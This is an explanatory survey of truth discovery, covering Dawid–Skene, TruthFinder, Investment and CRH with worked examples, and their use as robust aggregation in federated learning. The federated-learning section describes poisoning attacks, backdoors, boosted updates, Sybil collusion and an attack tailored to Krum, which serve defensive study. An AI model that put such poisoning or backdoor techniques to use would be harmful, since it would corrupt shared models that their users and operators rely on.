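# Truth discovery as a basis for robust aggregation

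## Combining conflicting reports when no source is known to be reliable

Truth discovery is the task of estimating correct values from conflicting reports when nobody knows in advance how reliable the sources are. The sources may be websites that list a mountain's height, crowd workers who label the same photograph, sensors in the same room, or AI agents that answer the same question. A vote or an average gives every source equal weight. Truth discovery instead estimates the correct values and each source's reliability together, usually without any verified answers to start from.

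*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) defines an object as anything of interest (a mountain's height, a politician's birthplace), a source as the place the information comes from, and a value as what one source reports about one object. The estimated truth is the value a method currently treats as correct for an object, and it may be wrong. The source weight is the number that sets how much a source counts in the consensus. Most methods assume that each object has exactly one correct value, which suits a book's ISBN but not its list of authors. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of attribute as single-truth and multi-truth.

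### Why the mean and the majority vote fail

Li and colleagues searched Google for the height of Mount Everest and found 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet among the top results. A majority vote would have picked 29,035, the most common figure, but the correct one was 29,029, which came from Wikipedia.

Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong (2021), in *RobustFed*, give a small case in which one can follow the arithmetic. Three crowd workers each answer five numerical tasks:

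| Task | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Mean | Weighted estimate | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.73 |

Worker 3 is off by 0.10 to 0.23 on every task, which makes the mean off by 0.03 to 0.07, although Worker 1 is never off by more than 0.01. A majority vote can't pick an answer, because no two workers give the same number on any task. If a fourth worker copied Worker 3, the vote on the first task would go to 1.90, the worst of the answers. Both rules treat each row separately, so they don't use the evidence in Worker 3's column, where the answers are far from the other workers' answers on task after task.

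Using that evidence requires weights, and choosing them is a circular problem. We could compute a good weighted average for each task if we knew how reliable the workers were, and we could determine their reliability from their errors if we knew the correct answers, but at the start we know neither.

### The general loop

Truth discovery methods deal with the circle by going round it. Li and colleagues reduce the many published algorithms to one procedure:

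1. Initialise. Give every source a starting weight, usually the same for all.
2. Truth step. Hold the weights fixed and recompute the estimated truth of every object. For numbers this can be the weighted mean, Σ w(s)·v(s) / Σ w(s), where w(s) is the weight of source s and v(s) its reported value. For categories it is the value whose supporters have the largest total weight.
3. Weight step. Hold the estimated truths fixed and recompute every source's weight, so that sources close to the consensus gain and distant ones lose.
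4. Stop when the weights or the estimated truths change by less than a preset threshold. Otherwise return to the truth step.

The table above illustrates the loop. Suppose the weight step sets each worker's weight to one divided by the worker's total distance from the estimated truth over the five tasks. With equal starting weights, the first estimates are the plain means. The workers' total distances from those means are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.52, so Worker 3's share of the weight drops from 33 to 20 per cent, and the estimate for the first task moves from 1.773 to 1.748. A second pass cuts Worker 3's share to 11 per cent and brings the estimate to 1.732, against a correct value of 1.72. The weighted estimates in the table, which Tahmasebian and colleagues took from an existing method called PM, match Worker 1's answers on all five tasks. This helps here because Worker 1 is the most accurate of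 the three, but it also shows that such a loop can come close to relying on a single source.

Researchers formulate this loop in several ways. Some write down the two update rules directly. Others minimise the sum, over all sources and objects, of the source weight times the distance between the report and the estimated truth. The method CRH does this by coordinate descent, which optimises one group of variables while holding the rest fixed, and so alternates between the two updates. A probabilistic version treats each report as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the truth, and the source weight as the precision, the reciprocal of the variance. Li and colleagues decline to rank these formulations and note that they lead to similar updates.

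Truth discovery relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that each source is consistent, meaning it is about equally likely to be right on every object, so a single weight can describe it. The second is that sources are independent, meaning they do not copy from each other, so true reports tend to coincide while false ones scatter. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, stresses the importance of independence when the sources are AI agents, since many deployed agents are variants of one underlying model and make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weak evidence of correctness.

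The starting weights also matter. If they are equal, the first truth step is just a vote or a mean, and every later step builds on it. Li and colleagues illustrate the intended result with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Only Source 2 gives Hawaii for Barack Obama, while the others give Kenya, and truth discovery overrules the majority because Source 2 is more reliable. Their table does not fully support this result. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, and all three differ on Gandhi. Sources 2 and 3 therefore have equal support in the data, and from equal weights only the tie over Gandhi can separate them. Hawaii can win if the tie goes to Source 2, but if it goes to Source 3, the loop can settle just as firmly on Kenya, and on Maryland as Washington's birthplace.

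More objects make such ties rarer, but they do not correct a method that starts from a bad consensus. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62 per cent of the true responses came from only one or two of the 18 systems. For such cases they favour starting with a few labelled answers, a trusted outside source, or information about the similarity among sources.

### A round of federated learning

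Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where what people type would help train a next-word predictor but includes their messages and passwords. A central server coordinates the clients, which are the phones or, in other settings, hospitals or banks.

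At the start of each round, the server sends the current model, a long vector of parameters w, to a random selection of clients. Each client k trains its copy for one or more passes over its own data, which gives slightly different parameters w(k). It sends back the difference, δ(k) = w(k) − w, called the client update. The server combines the updates into one, adds the result to the model, and begins the next round.

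The original rule for combining them is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

new w = w + Σ (n(k)/n) · δ(k)

Here n(k) is the number of training examples on client k and n is the total. Weighting by data size makes every example count equally, whichever device holds it. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two neural networks for digit recognition fails when they start from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters and trained on different data, their average had a lower loss (error on the training objective) than either model alone. In every FedAvg round, clients start from the same parameters, which also makes their updates comparable.

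FedAvg weights each client by the amount of data it reports having, which doesn't indicate how reliable the client is. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME* that a malicious client can overstate the size of its data set to gain influence, so they weight all clients equally.

Equal weights do not solve the problem either. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single client that knows the others' updates can force any result. The attacker subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target and divides the difference by its own weight. With ten equally weighted clients, nine of which send 1 for some parameter, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −59. Many truth discovery methods also output a weighted average, but their weights depend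 on the reports, so this proof does not settle whether they are safe.

### What malicious clients can do

In distributed computing, a Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through a fault or by design. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that such machines can have full knowledge of the system and the learning algorithm, whereas the attacks in the experimental literature are more specific.

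In the crudest attack, a client adds Gaussian noise to its update or its training images, which degrades the model without steering it toward any particular error. If the noise is moderate, the update may have about the same size and spread as an honest one, so the server has trouble detecting it.

A boosted update is one that the client has multiplied by a factor well above 1. Averaging over many clients dilutes any one contribution, and boosting makes up for the dilution.

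In label flipping, the attacker mislabels training data, for instance by marking pictures of cats as dogs, and then trains the model normally. The server sees only the resulting parameters. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) classes this as data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker instead manipulates the local model or the update directly. *FLTrust* concentrates on model poisoning because earlier work had found it more effective.

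In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the global model give a chosen wrong answer on certain inputs, such as images that contain a particular pixel pattern, while behaving normally on all others. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model reads 30 km/h speed-limit signs as 80 km/h. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a test on clean data may not reveal the backdoor. The attacker can also constrain local training to keep the poisoned update close to honest ones in both direction and length.

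Clients can strengthen any of these attacks by colluding, which means coordinating what they send. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts the Sybil attack, in which one attacker or a small group operates many client identities, as a prominent case. Collusion is the hardest threat to handle for a method that infers reliability from agreement, because the colluders can create that agreement themselves.

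### The standard defences

Five defences recur as baselines in the experiments on truth discovery for federated learning.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the values that the clients sent for that parameter and keeps the middle one, so an extreme value affects the result no more than one just past the middle would.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards a fixed fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest, so β must be at least the fraction of malicious clients. Yin and colleagues analyzed training on m machines, each with n independent examples, where a fraction α of the machines are Byzantine. For strongly convex problems (those whose loss has a single well-defined minimum), they showed that no method can bring the error below the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm), and that the trimmed mean reaches this rate up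 to logarithmic factors.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's whole update. Assuming at most f of n clients are malicious, the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and takes the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. The score counts only near neighbours because attackers can collude. If it counted all distances, one attacker could send a far-off vector that shifts the average of all updates, and a second could submit that average and have it selected.

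In FLTrust, the server compares each client's update with its own, which it computes from a small, clean "root" data set collected by the operator. A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between the two updates (a measure of how nearly they point the same way), with negative scores set to zero. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. Cao and colleagues report that with fewer than 100 root examples, FLTrust withstood attacks by 40 to 60 per cent of clients. Rules that depend on an honest majority cannot guarantee robustness across that range. However, the root data must resemble the clients' data reasonably well, and many applications have no such data set.

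FLAME, a defence against backdoors by Nguyen and colleagues, filters the clients' models before averaging. It clusters the models by the angles between them, requires the surviving cluster to contain more than half of the clients, and drops the rest as outliers. It then shrinks any surviving update longer than the median length, averages with equal weights, and adds Gaussian noise to remove what remains of a backdoor.

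None of these rules withstands every attack. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can optimise against it. Cao and colleagues found that an attack tailored to Krum raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 10 to 90 per cent.

### Clients as sources

The step from crowd work to federated learning is short. Tahmasebian and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to make the connection, treat each client as a worker, each model parameter as a task and the client's value for that parameter as its answer. In the terms used so far:

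| Truth discovery | Crowd work | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Worker | Client |
| Object | Task | Model parameter |
| Report | Answer | Client update, one value per parameter |
| Estimated truth | Inferred answer | Combined update |
| Source weight | Worker's reliability | Client's weight in the average |

In some respects, truth discovery suits federated learning better than crowdsourcing. Crowd workers typically answer a few tasks each, whereas every participating client reports on every parameter and may do so again in later rounds, which gives the server a history to use. But a million parameters from one client all come from a single training run on a single data set, so they provide less evidence about that client's reliability than a million independent tests would.

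Mount Everest has a height whether or not any website reports it, but there is no such independent fact behind a client update. Ebron, Zhang and Yang, in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, use "ground-truth" update to mean the combined update itself, a weighted average of what the clients sent. If all clients draw their data from one distribution, there is something close to such a fact, because each honest client estimates the same gradient, the direction in which the shared loss changes fastest. The analysis of Krum assumes this. Where the distributions differ, each client k has its own loss function f(k), and the overall objective is a mixture, Σ p(k)·f(k), whose proportions p(k) somebody has to choose. Different proportions give a different correct update, so the weights help to define the target as well as to estimate it.

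The other difference is that disagreement is weaker evidence of error in federated learning. Among the crowd workers in the table, distance from the consensus was a fair sign of error, but federated clients usually hold data drawn from different distributions (non-iid data), so honest updates differ too. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists the common forms: clients may differ in how often each label occurs, what the inputs look like, how inputs relate to labels, the amount of data, or time and place. Experimenters usually simulate differences in label frequency by drawing each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the skew; at small α a client may see only a few of the classes. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose scans reflect its regional patients.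 The hospital's update points in a different direction from the others because its patients differ, but the server cannot inspect the scans to find that out.

A weight step that penalises distance will discount such a hospital along with the attackers, and so will the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. According to Dang and colleagues, these three are more reliable when honest updates lie close together. Ebron and colleagues make this a main argument for weighting clients instead of removing them, because an outlier may be an attack or the only contribution from an under-represented group, and a small weight keeps some of it. *ProDiGy* (2025) shows how badly heterogeneity can hurt accuracy. It compared robust aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes, with three of ten clients malicious. On strongly non-iid data, the worst-case accuracy of the rules other than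 ProDiGy's own was frequently no better than random guessing, about 10 per cent.

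## TruthFinder and the Dawid–Skene model for conflicting factual answers

Many questions have one right answer from a list, such as which symptom a patient has, where a politician was born, or whether two listings describe the same product. A method can't average these answers, and it usually can't measure the distance between them either. If a politician was born in Hawaii, Texas and Kenya are equally wrong. The method has only the pattern of agreement to work with. The Dawid–Skene model of 1979 explains that pattern by modeling statistically how sources make mistakes. TruthFinder, from 2007, uses a pair of update rules designed for websites.

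### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their model gives each source s a table of error rates, which later authors call a confusion matrix. Its entry π(s)[j, l] is the probability that s reports l when the truth is j.

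*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a crowd worker who recognises 80 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones. When this worker answers "true", the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. An answer of "false" raises the odds that the claim is false by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The two answers therefore carry different amounts of evidence, which a single reliability score could not represent.

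The model assumes that answer j is the truth with probability p[j], and that each source's report then follows row j of its own matrix. If v(s,o) is what source s reports about object o, the probability of all the reports together is

Π(over objects o) Σ(over answers j) p[j] · Π(over sources s) π(s)[j, v(s,o)]

The aim is to find the error rates that maximise this probability. Because the truths are unknown, no direct formula gives these rates, so Dawid and Skene used expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

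1. **Expectation, the truth step.** Hold the error rates fixed and compute the probability q(o)[j] that the truth about object o is j. It equals p[j] · Π(over s) π(s)[j, v(s,o)], divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible answers.
2. **Maximisation, the weight step.** Hold those probabilities fixed and recompute the error rates as if they were fractional counts. π(s)[j, l] becomes the sum of q(o)[j] over the objects for which s reported l, divided by the sum of q(o)[j] over all objects that s reported on. p[j] becomes the average of q(o)[j].

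The estimated truth is the answer with the highest final probability. The truth step passes the probability of each answer to the weight step, rather than a single winner as a vote would. Suppose five sources, each right 80 per cent of the time, split three to two between two answers that were equally likely beforehand. The majority's answer then has a probability of 0.8, so the weight step credits each of the three sources that gave it with 0.8 of a success and each of the other two with 0.2. The procedure is fast by current standards, although Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the computation required grows only linearly with the numbers of items and annotators.

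Estimating a full matrix takes a lot of data. With four possible answers, each source has twelve free error rates, and Zheng and colleagues found that most workers on real crowdsourcing platforms answer only a few tasks. The one-coin model therefore reduces each source to one number, its accuracy b(s). *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) explains that the name comes from treating every worker as a biased coin. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) also describes a two-coin version for questions with two possible answers. It gives each source one accuracy for true claims and another for false claims.

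With k possible answers, the one-coin model spreads a source's errors evenly, so that each wrong answer has probability (1 − b(s))/(k − 1). The weight step sets b(s) to the average probability of the answers that s gave. If all answers are equally likely beforehand, taking logarithms turns the truth step into a weighted vote, a connection that *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) draws for the full model as well. The source weight is

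w(s) = ln[ (k − 1) · b(s) / (1 − b(s)) ]

When a question has two possible answers, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time has weight 2.20, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has weight 0.41. The better source outvotes five of the weaker sources but not six. A source that does worse than random guessing has a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

EM never lowers the probability it is maximising, but it can stop at a local maximum. In the one-coin model with two equally likely answers, reversing every estimated truth and replacing every accuracy b with 1 − b fits the reports equally well. The reports alone therefore can't determine whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong, so the result depends on where EM starts. Two papers choose starting points that assume sources are right more often than not. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak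 Supervision Method* (2024) starts from a majority vote, and *SkillAggregation* (2024) draws the initial accuracies at random between 0.5 and 1.

### TruthFinder and Investment

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu designed TruthFinder for websites that contradict each other. Each site has a trustworthiness T(s), the probability that a value it gives is true, and each value has a confidence C(v). Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, start every site at 0.8 and then repeat four calculations:

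1. Add up the support for each value: σ(v) = −Σ ln(1 − T(s)), over the sites that give v.
2. Add support from similar values: σ\*(v) = σ(v) + ρ · Σ σ(v′) · sim(v, v′), over the other values for the same object.
3. Convert the total into a confidence: C(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ\*(v))).
4. Set T(s) to the average confidence of all the values that s gives.

If sites err independently, the probability that every site supporting a value is wrong is the product of their error probabilities, 1 − T(s). The score σ(v) is minus the logarithm of that product, which is why the sum contains logarithms. The similarity term lets a value gain support from similar values, and this support can be one-way. For example, a site that lists authors A and B for a book supports the longer list A, B and C, but a site with the longer list does not support the shorter one.

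TruthFinder's third calculation multiplies the sum by a damping factor γ below 1 and passes the result through a logistic curve. Without this step, ten sites with trustworthiness 0.8 would leave a probability of 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million, that their shared value is false. Websites often copy each other, so their agreement rarely justifies that much confidence. At γ = 0.1, the same ten sites produce a confidence of 0.83.

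Damping limits how much trust sites gain from popular values, which affects the next pass. It does not change which value wins in the current pass, because the curve preserves the order of the scores. Waguih and Berti-Équille varied γ from 0.2 to 0.8 on a data set about book authors and found no significant change in precision. Damping treats a group of supporters the same whether or not its members copied each other.

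TruthFinder resembles a one-coin model, but it has no equivalent of a negative weight. If we leave out similarity, even a value supported by only one poor site has a confidence above 0.5, so every site's trustworthiness stays above 0.5 after the first pass.

Investment, a method by Jeff Pasternack and Dan Roth, treats sources as investors in their claims. Each source divides its weight equally among its claims, and a value with a total stake of x receives x^1.2 votes. These votes are divided among the value's supporters in proportion to their stakes, and a source's new weight is the sum of the votes it receives. Because the exponent exceeds 1, sources gain more from shared claims: two sources with equal stakes in the same value each receive about 15 per cent more than they would have alone. Li and colleagues class Investment with the purely iterative methods. Its rules do not state an objective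 to minimise or maximise, so there is no quantity for judging whether a pass has improved the result.

### The birthplace table, worked through

The birthplace example from Li and colleagues is small enough to calculate by hand. In full, it reads:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority vote | Truth discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya | Hawaii |
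| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia | Virginia |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Delhi (tie) | Porbandar |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York | New York |

To run the one-coin model on this example, we assume that each politician has three possible birthplaces, all equally likely beforehand, and that the starting vote breaks the three-way tie over Gandhi in favour of Porbandar. Source 1 then agrees with the vote on two of the six politicians, Source 2 on five and Source 3 on four. Their accuracies are 0.33, 0.83 and 0.67, and their weights are ln 1, ln 10 and ln 4, or 0, 2.30 and 1.39. Kenya has a total weight of 1.39 from Sources 1 and 3, and loses to Hawaii, which has 2.30 from Source 2. After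 one pass, the model's answers match the last column of the table for all six politicians.

Later passes do not leave it there:

| Pass | Accuracy of Sources 1, 2 and 3 | Hawaii / Kenya | Virginia / Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.83, 0.67 | 67% / 27% | 67% / 27% |
| 2 | 0.18, 0.81, 0.61 | 78% / 13% | 47% / 40% |
| 3 | 0.11, 0.80, 0.60 | 82% / 8% | 34% / 50% |

No other source agrees with Source 1 on four of the six politicians, so its estimated accuracy falls below the one-third that guessing would achieve. Its weight becomes negative, and its support for Virginia and Kenya now counts against both answers. By the third pass, the model chooses Hawaii for Obama, which is correct, and Maryland for Washington, which is wrong. It reaches the same two answers whether the tie is broken for Delhi or Mumbai. Six objects are too few to distinguish a poor source from one that is systematically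 wrong.

The result also depends on the assumed number of possible answers. If each politician had ten possible birthplaces, Kenya would beat Hawaii in the first pass, with odds of 81 to 45. Two sources that err independently would rarely give the same wrong answer out of nine, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it is when there are only two wrong answers.

TruthFinder never chooses Hawaii if all sources start with equal trust. With T = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and similarity ignored, values with one supporter have a confidence of 0.540, and those with two have 0.580. Sources 2 and 3 each give four shared values and two unshared ones, so both have a trust of 0.567 after the first pass, while Source 1 has 0.553. On the second pass, Kenya has a confidence of 0.541 and Hawaii 0.521. Kenya stays ahead because Sources 2 and 3 remain equally trusted on every later pass and Source 1 always adds to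 Kenya's confidence.

### When a minority answer wins, rightly or wrongly

A minority answer wins when its supporters' weights add up to more than the other side's. For TruthFinder, this means that one site beats two when its error probability is smaller than the product of theirs. A site with trustworthiness 0.9 overrules two with 0.6 each, since 0.1 is less than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A site's weight has to come from outside information or from other objects on which it agreed with the consensus.

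The credit is the same whether the dissenting answer is true or false. If Source 2 gave Kenya for Obama and the other two gave Hawaii, the calculation above would not change, and the first pass would overrule a correct majority. This can happen whenever a generally accurate source is unreliable on one subject, such as an encyclopaedia that is accurate on geography but out of date on company directors. It can also happen when the majority is wrong on many objects, because sources then earn credit for sharing its errors.

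Zheng and colleagues give an example in which three workers judge six pairs of product listings and the method PM correctly accepts one worker's answer over the other two. PM weights each worker by −ln(own mistakes / most mistakes by any worker). It finds three, two and one mistakes for Workers 1, 2 and 3, and so accepts Worker 3's answer on the sixth pair. But the vote on the first pair was tied, and the example breaks the tie correctly. If the tie had been broken the other way, each worker would have had two apparent mistakes and a weight of zero, and PM would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

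### The assumption of independent errors

Both methods multiply probabilities across sources, which is valid only if sources err independently given the truth. This means that once we know the right answer, learning that one source got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. Sources can agree on correct answers without violating this assumption, because the truth explains their agreement, but they violate it if they share more mistakes than chance would produce.

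*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the independence assumption for crowd work because participants generally do not know each other and work in different places. This defence does not extend to websites, which can copy each other. Suppose a site that is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions has four copies. The one-coin model multiplies the odds of their answer by 1.5 five times, to 7.6, which exceeds the 5.7 of an independent source that is right 85 per cent of the time. The weight step then increases the copied answer's advantage, because the five sites agree on every object and their estimated accuracies rise.

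The same problem arises when language models label data. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a result by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can reverse which label is best. Berti-Equille found that classical estimators can even invert the accuracy ranking of AI agents built on the same base model.

### How the methods compare on real data

No method wins throughout, and the margin over a plain vote is often small. Waguih and Berti-Équille reimplemented twelve truth discovery algorithms and ran them on five collections of web data. The table gives precision, the share of values accepted as true that really were true:

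| Data set | Majority vote | TruthFinder | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.994 (3-Estimates) |
| Flight times and gates | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.911 (Accu) |
| Weather | 0.631 | 0.644 | 0.644 (TruthFinder) |
| City populations | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.854 (AccuNoDep) |
| Biographies | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.709 (2-Estimates) |

The table leaves out a perfect score on books by an EM method called MLE. That test used reformatted data, and the reported measures imply that the data contained no false values to reject. TruthFinder beat voting on two data sets and lost on three. The only large gain over voting was on flights, where Accu, which looks for copying between sources, took about 120 times as long as voting. For most data sets, the reference answers cover only a small part of the data (100 of 1,263 books, and less than 0.1 per cent of the biographical items), so differences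 of a few thousandths mean little.

Waguih and Berti-Équille also generated 9,120 artificial data sets with known true values. When most sources were accurate, nearly all methods had a precision close to 1, and voting did as well as the rest. In a harder test, 80 per cent of the sources were always wrong and 20 per cent were always right. With few distinct values per object, most methods scored between 0.1 and 0.4, worse than random guessing. The reliable minority should have given truth discovery an advantage, but the methods learned their weights from a consensus dominated by the unreliable sources.

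More distinct values per object helped, because the false reports were then spread across more values. In a milder version, the bad sources were right 20 per cent of the time and the good ones 80 per cent. SimpleLCA, a close relative of the one-coin model, stayed above 0.55 once objects had four or more distinct values, while the other methods reached 0.5 only with seven or more.

The Dawid–Skene model has a better record on crowd work. Zheng and colleagues compared seventeen methods on five data sets, four of them categorical. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except those for product matching, which are F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall). Accuracy would be misleading for product matching because only about one pair of products in eight was a true match, so a method that rejected every pair would have been 88 per cent accurate.

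| Task | Answers per task | Majority vote | One accuracy per worker (ZC) | Dawid–Skene | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product matching | 3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 (Dawid–Skene) |
| Tweet sentiment | 20 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 (six methods tied) |
| Document relevance | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 61.6 (LFC) |
| Adult content rating | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 36.5 (PM) |

The full confusion matrix helped most where workers made some kinds of error more often than others. A worker comparing two products needs to spot only one difference to reject a match, but must check every feature to confirm one. Workers were therefore good at rejecting pairs and poor at accepting them, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two abilities. On document relevance, the model that used one accuracy figure per worker did worse than voting. Models that added task difficulty or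 workers' special skills brought no consistent improvement, and some took over an hour, compared with eleven seconds for Dawid–Skene. On the fifth data set, which contained numerical ratings, the plain mean beat every method that weighted the workers.

Better initial estimates of worker reliability sometimes helped. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues set each worker's initial reliability from 20 tasks with known answers. This raised the one-number model's accuracy on document relevance by 7 percentage points but Dawid–Skene's by only 0.1, and it made some other methods slightly worse.

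Advice on using language models as annotators is similar. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) chooses majority voting, citing earlier studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when agreement between models is low or when particular models have systematic biases. These recommendations are compatible, since weighting annotators adds little when all of them are good, but neither solves the problem of shared errors.

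A language model can also take over the truth step itself. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* gave models the conflicting values for one book, film or flight at a time and asked for the correct ones. The F1 scores were:

| Data set | Majority vote | Best classical method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.577 | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
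| Film directors | 0.583 | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| Flights | 0.787 | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.812 | 0.336 |

The best classical method was LTM, a probabilistic model that allows several true values, though an iterative weighted vote tied with it on flights. The GPT-4o-mini column shows the best of 16 prompts for each data set, while the classical methods used their default settings, so the comparison favors GPT-4o-mini. Still, 23 of the 24 results from prompts that named the subject matter were better than all four classical methods. Wording mattered a great deal for books, where prompts that used only the general terms "entities" and "sources" scored at most 0.531, below a majority vote.

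Little of this advantage can come from estimating reliability, because a model that sees one object at a time cannot learn how accurate each source is on other objects. Recall of the facts explains little of it on flights, where replacing the flight numbers with meaningless codes lowered the best score only from 0.912 to 0.905. Differences in format are a likelier cause. Sources wrote the same departure time in different ways, and a classical method that compared the text literally split the support among these variants, whereas a language model can recognise them as one answer. The gain was not consistent across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on books, but it recovered only 22 per cent of the correct values with the flight prompt that worked best for GPT-4o-mini.

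## CRH, which finds the consensus and the source weights by coordinate descent

Counting agreements ignores how far a wrong numerical report is from the truth. If the true temperature is 80°F, a forecast of 79 is much better than one of 70, although neither matches. CRH, short for Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data, measures the distance between each report and the estimated truth and adds up these distances for each source. Li, Li and colleagues designed it for records that mix numbers with categories, such as forecasts that give both a temperature and a description of the weather (*Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, 2014). Tahmasebian and colleagues used CRH, under the name PM, to produce the weighted estimates in their table of heights.

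### The objective and its constraint

Let v(s,o) be the value that source s reports about object o, and x(o) the estimated truth. A loss function d measures the distance between the two. The loss of a source is its total deviation from the estimated truths:

L(s) = Σ(over objects o) d(x(o), v(s,o))

CRH chooses the estimated truths and the source weights together, so as to minimise

Σ(over sources s) w(s) · L(s)

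A deviation from a heavily weighted source adds more to this sum than the same deviation from a lightly weighted one, so minimising the sum pulls the estimated truths toward the heavily weighted sources.

Without a constraint on the weights, the problem has a useless solution in which all the weights are zero and the sum is zero whatever the estimated truths are. If weights can be negative, the sum has no minimum. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 does not help much, because the sum is still zero when any one source has all the weight and its reports become the estimated truths.

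Li and colleagues instead require that

Σ(over sources s) exp(−w(s)) = 1

Every term in this sum is positive, so none can exceed 1, and therefore no weight can be negative. With two or more sources, the weights can't all be zero, because each zero weight adds 1 to the sum. Raising one source's weight shrinks its term, so another source's term has to grow, which lowers that source's weight.

### The weight step

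With the estimated truths fixed, every L(s) is a known number and only the weights remain to be found. Writing u(s) for exp(−w(s)) turns the problem into minimising −Σ L(s) · ln u(s) subject to Σ u(s) = 1. This function is convex (bowl-shaped), so any minimum is the global one. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each u(s) to zero gives

−L(s)/u(s) + λ = 0, so u(s) = L(s)/λ

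Because the u(s) must add up to 1, λ equals the total loss of all sources. The source weight is therefore

w(s) = −ln( L(s) / total loss )

A source that accounts for half of the total loss has a weight of 0.69, and one that accounts for 1 per cent has a weight of 4.61. Each tenfold reduction in a source's share of the loss adds 2.30 to its weight.

When there are many sources, the logarithm penalizes a bad one only mildly. Suppose that 99 sources have equal losses and one has ten times as much. The bad source gets a weight of 2.39 and the others get 4.69 each, so it still counts about half as much as a good one. To separate the sources more sharply, Li and colleagues divide by the largest loss instead of the total in their experiments, which subtracts the worst source's weight from every weight. Here, the bad source's weight drops to zero and the others' to 2.30. For yes-or-no questions,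 this version is the same rule that PM applied to the product listings, which weights each worker by their number of mistakes.

### The truth step

With the weights fixed, CRH can find each object's consensus value x(o) separately by minimising Σ w(s) · d(x(o), v(s,o)), where the sum is over the sources s. The result depends on the loss function d.

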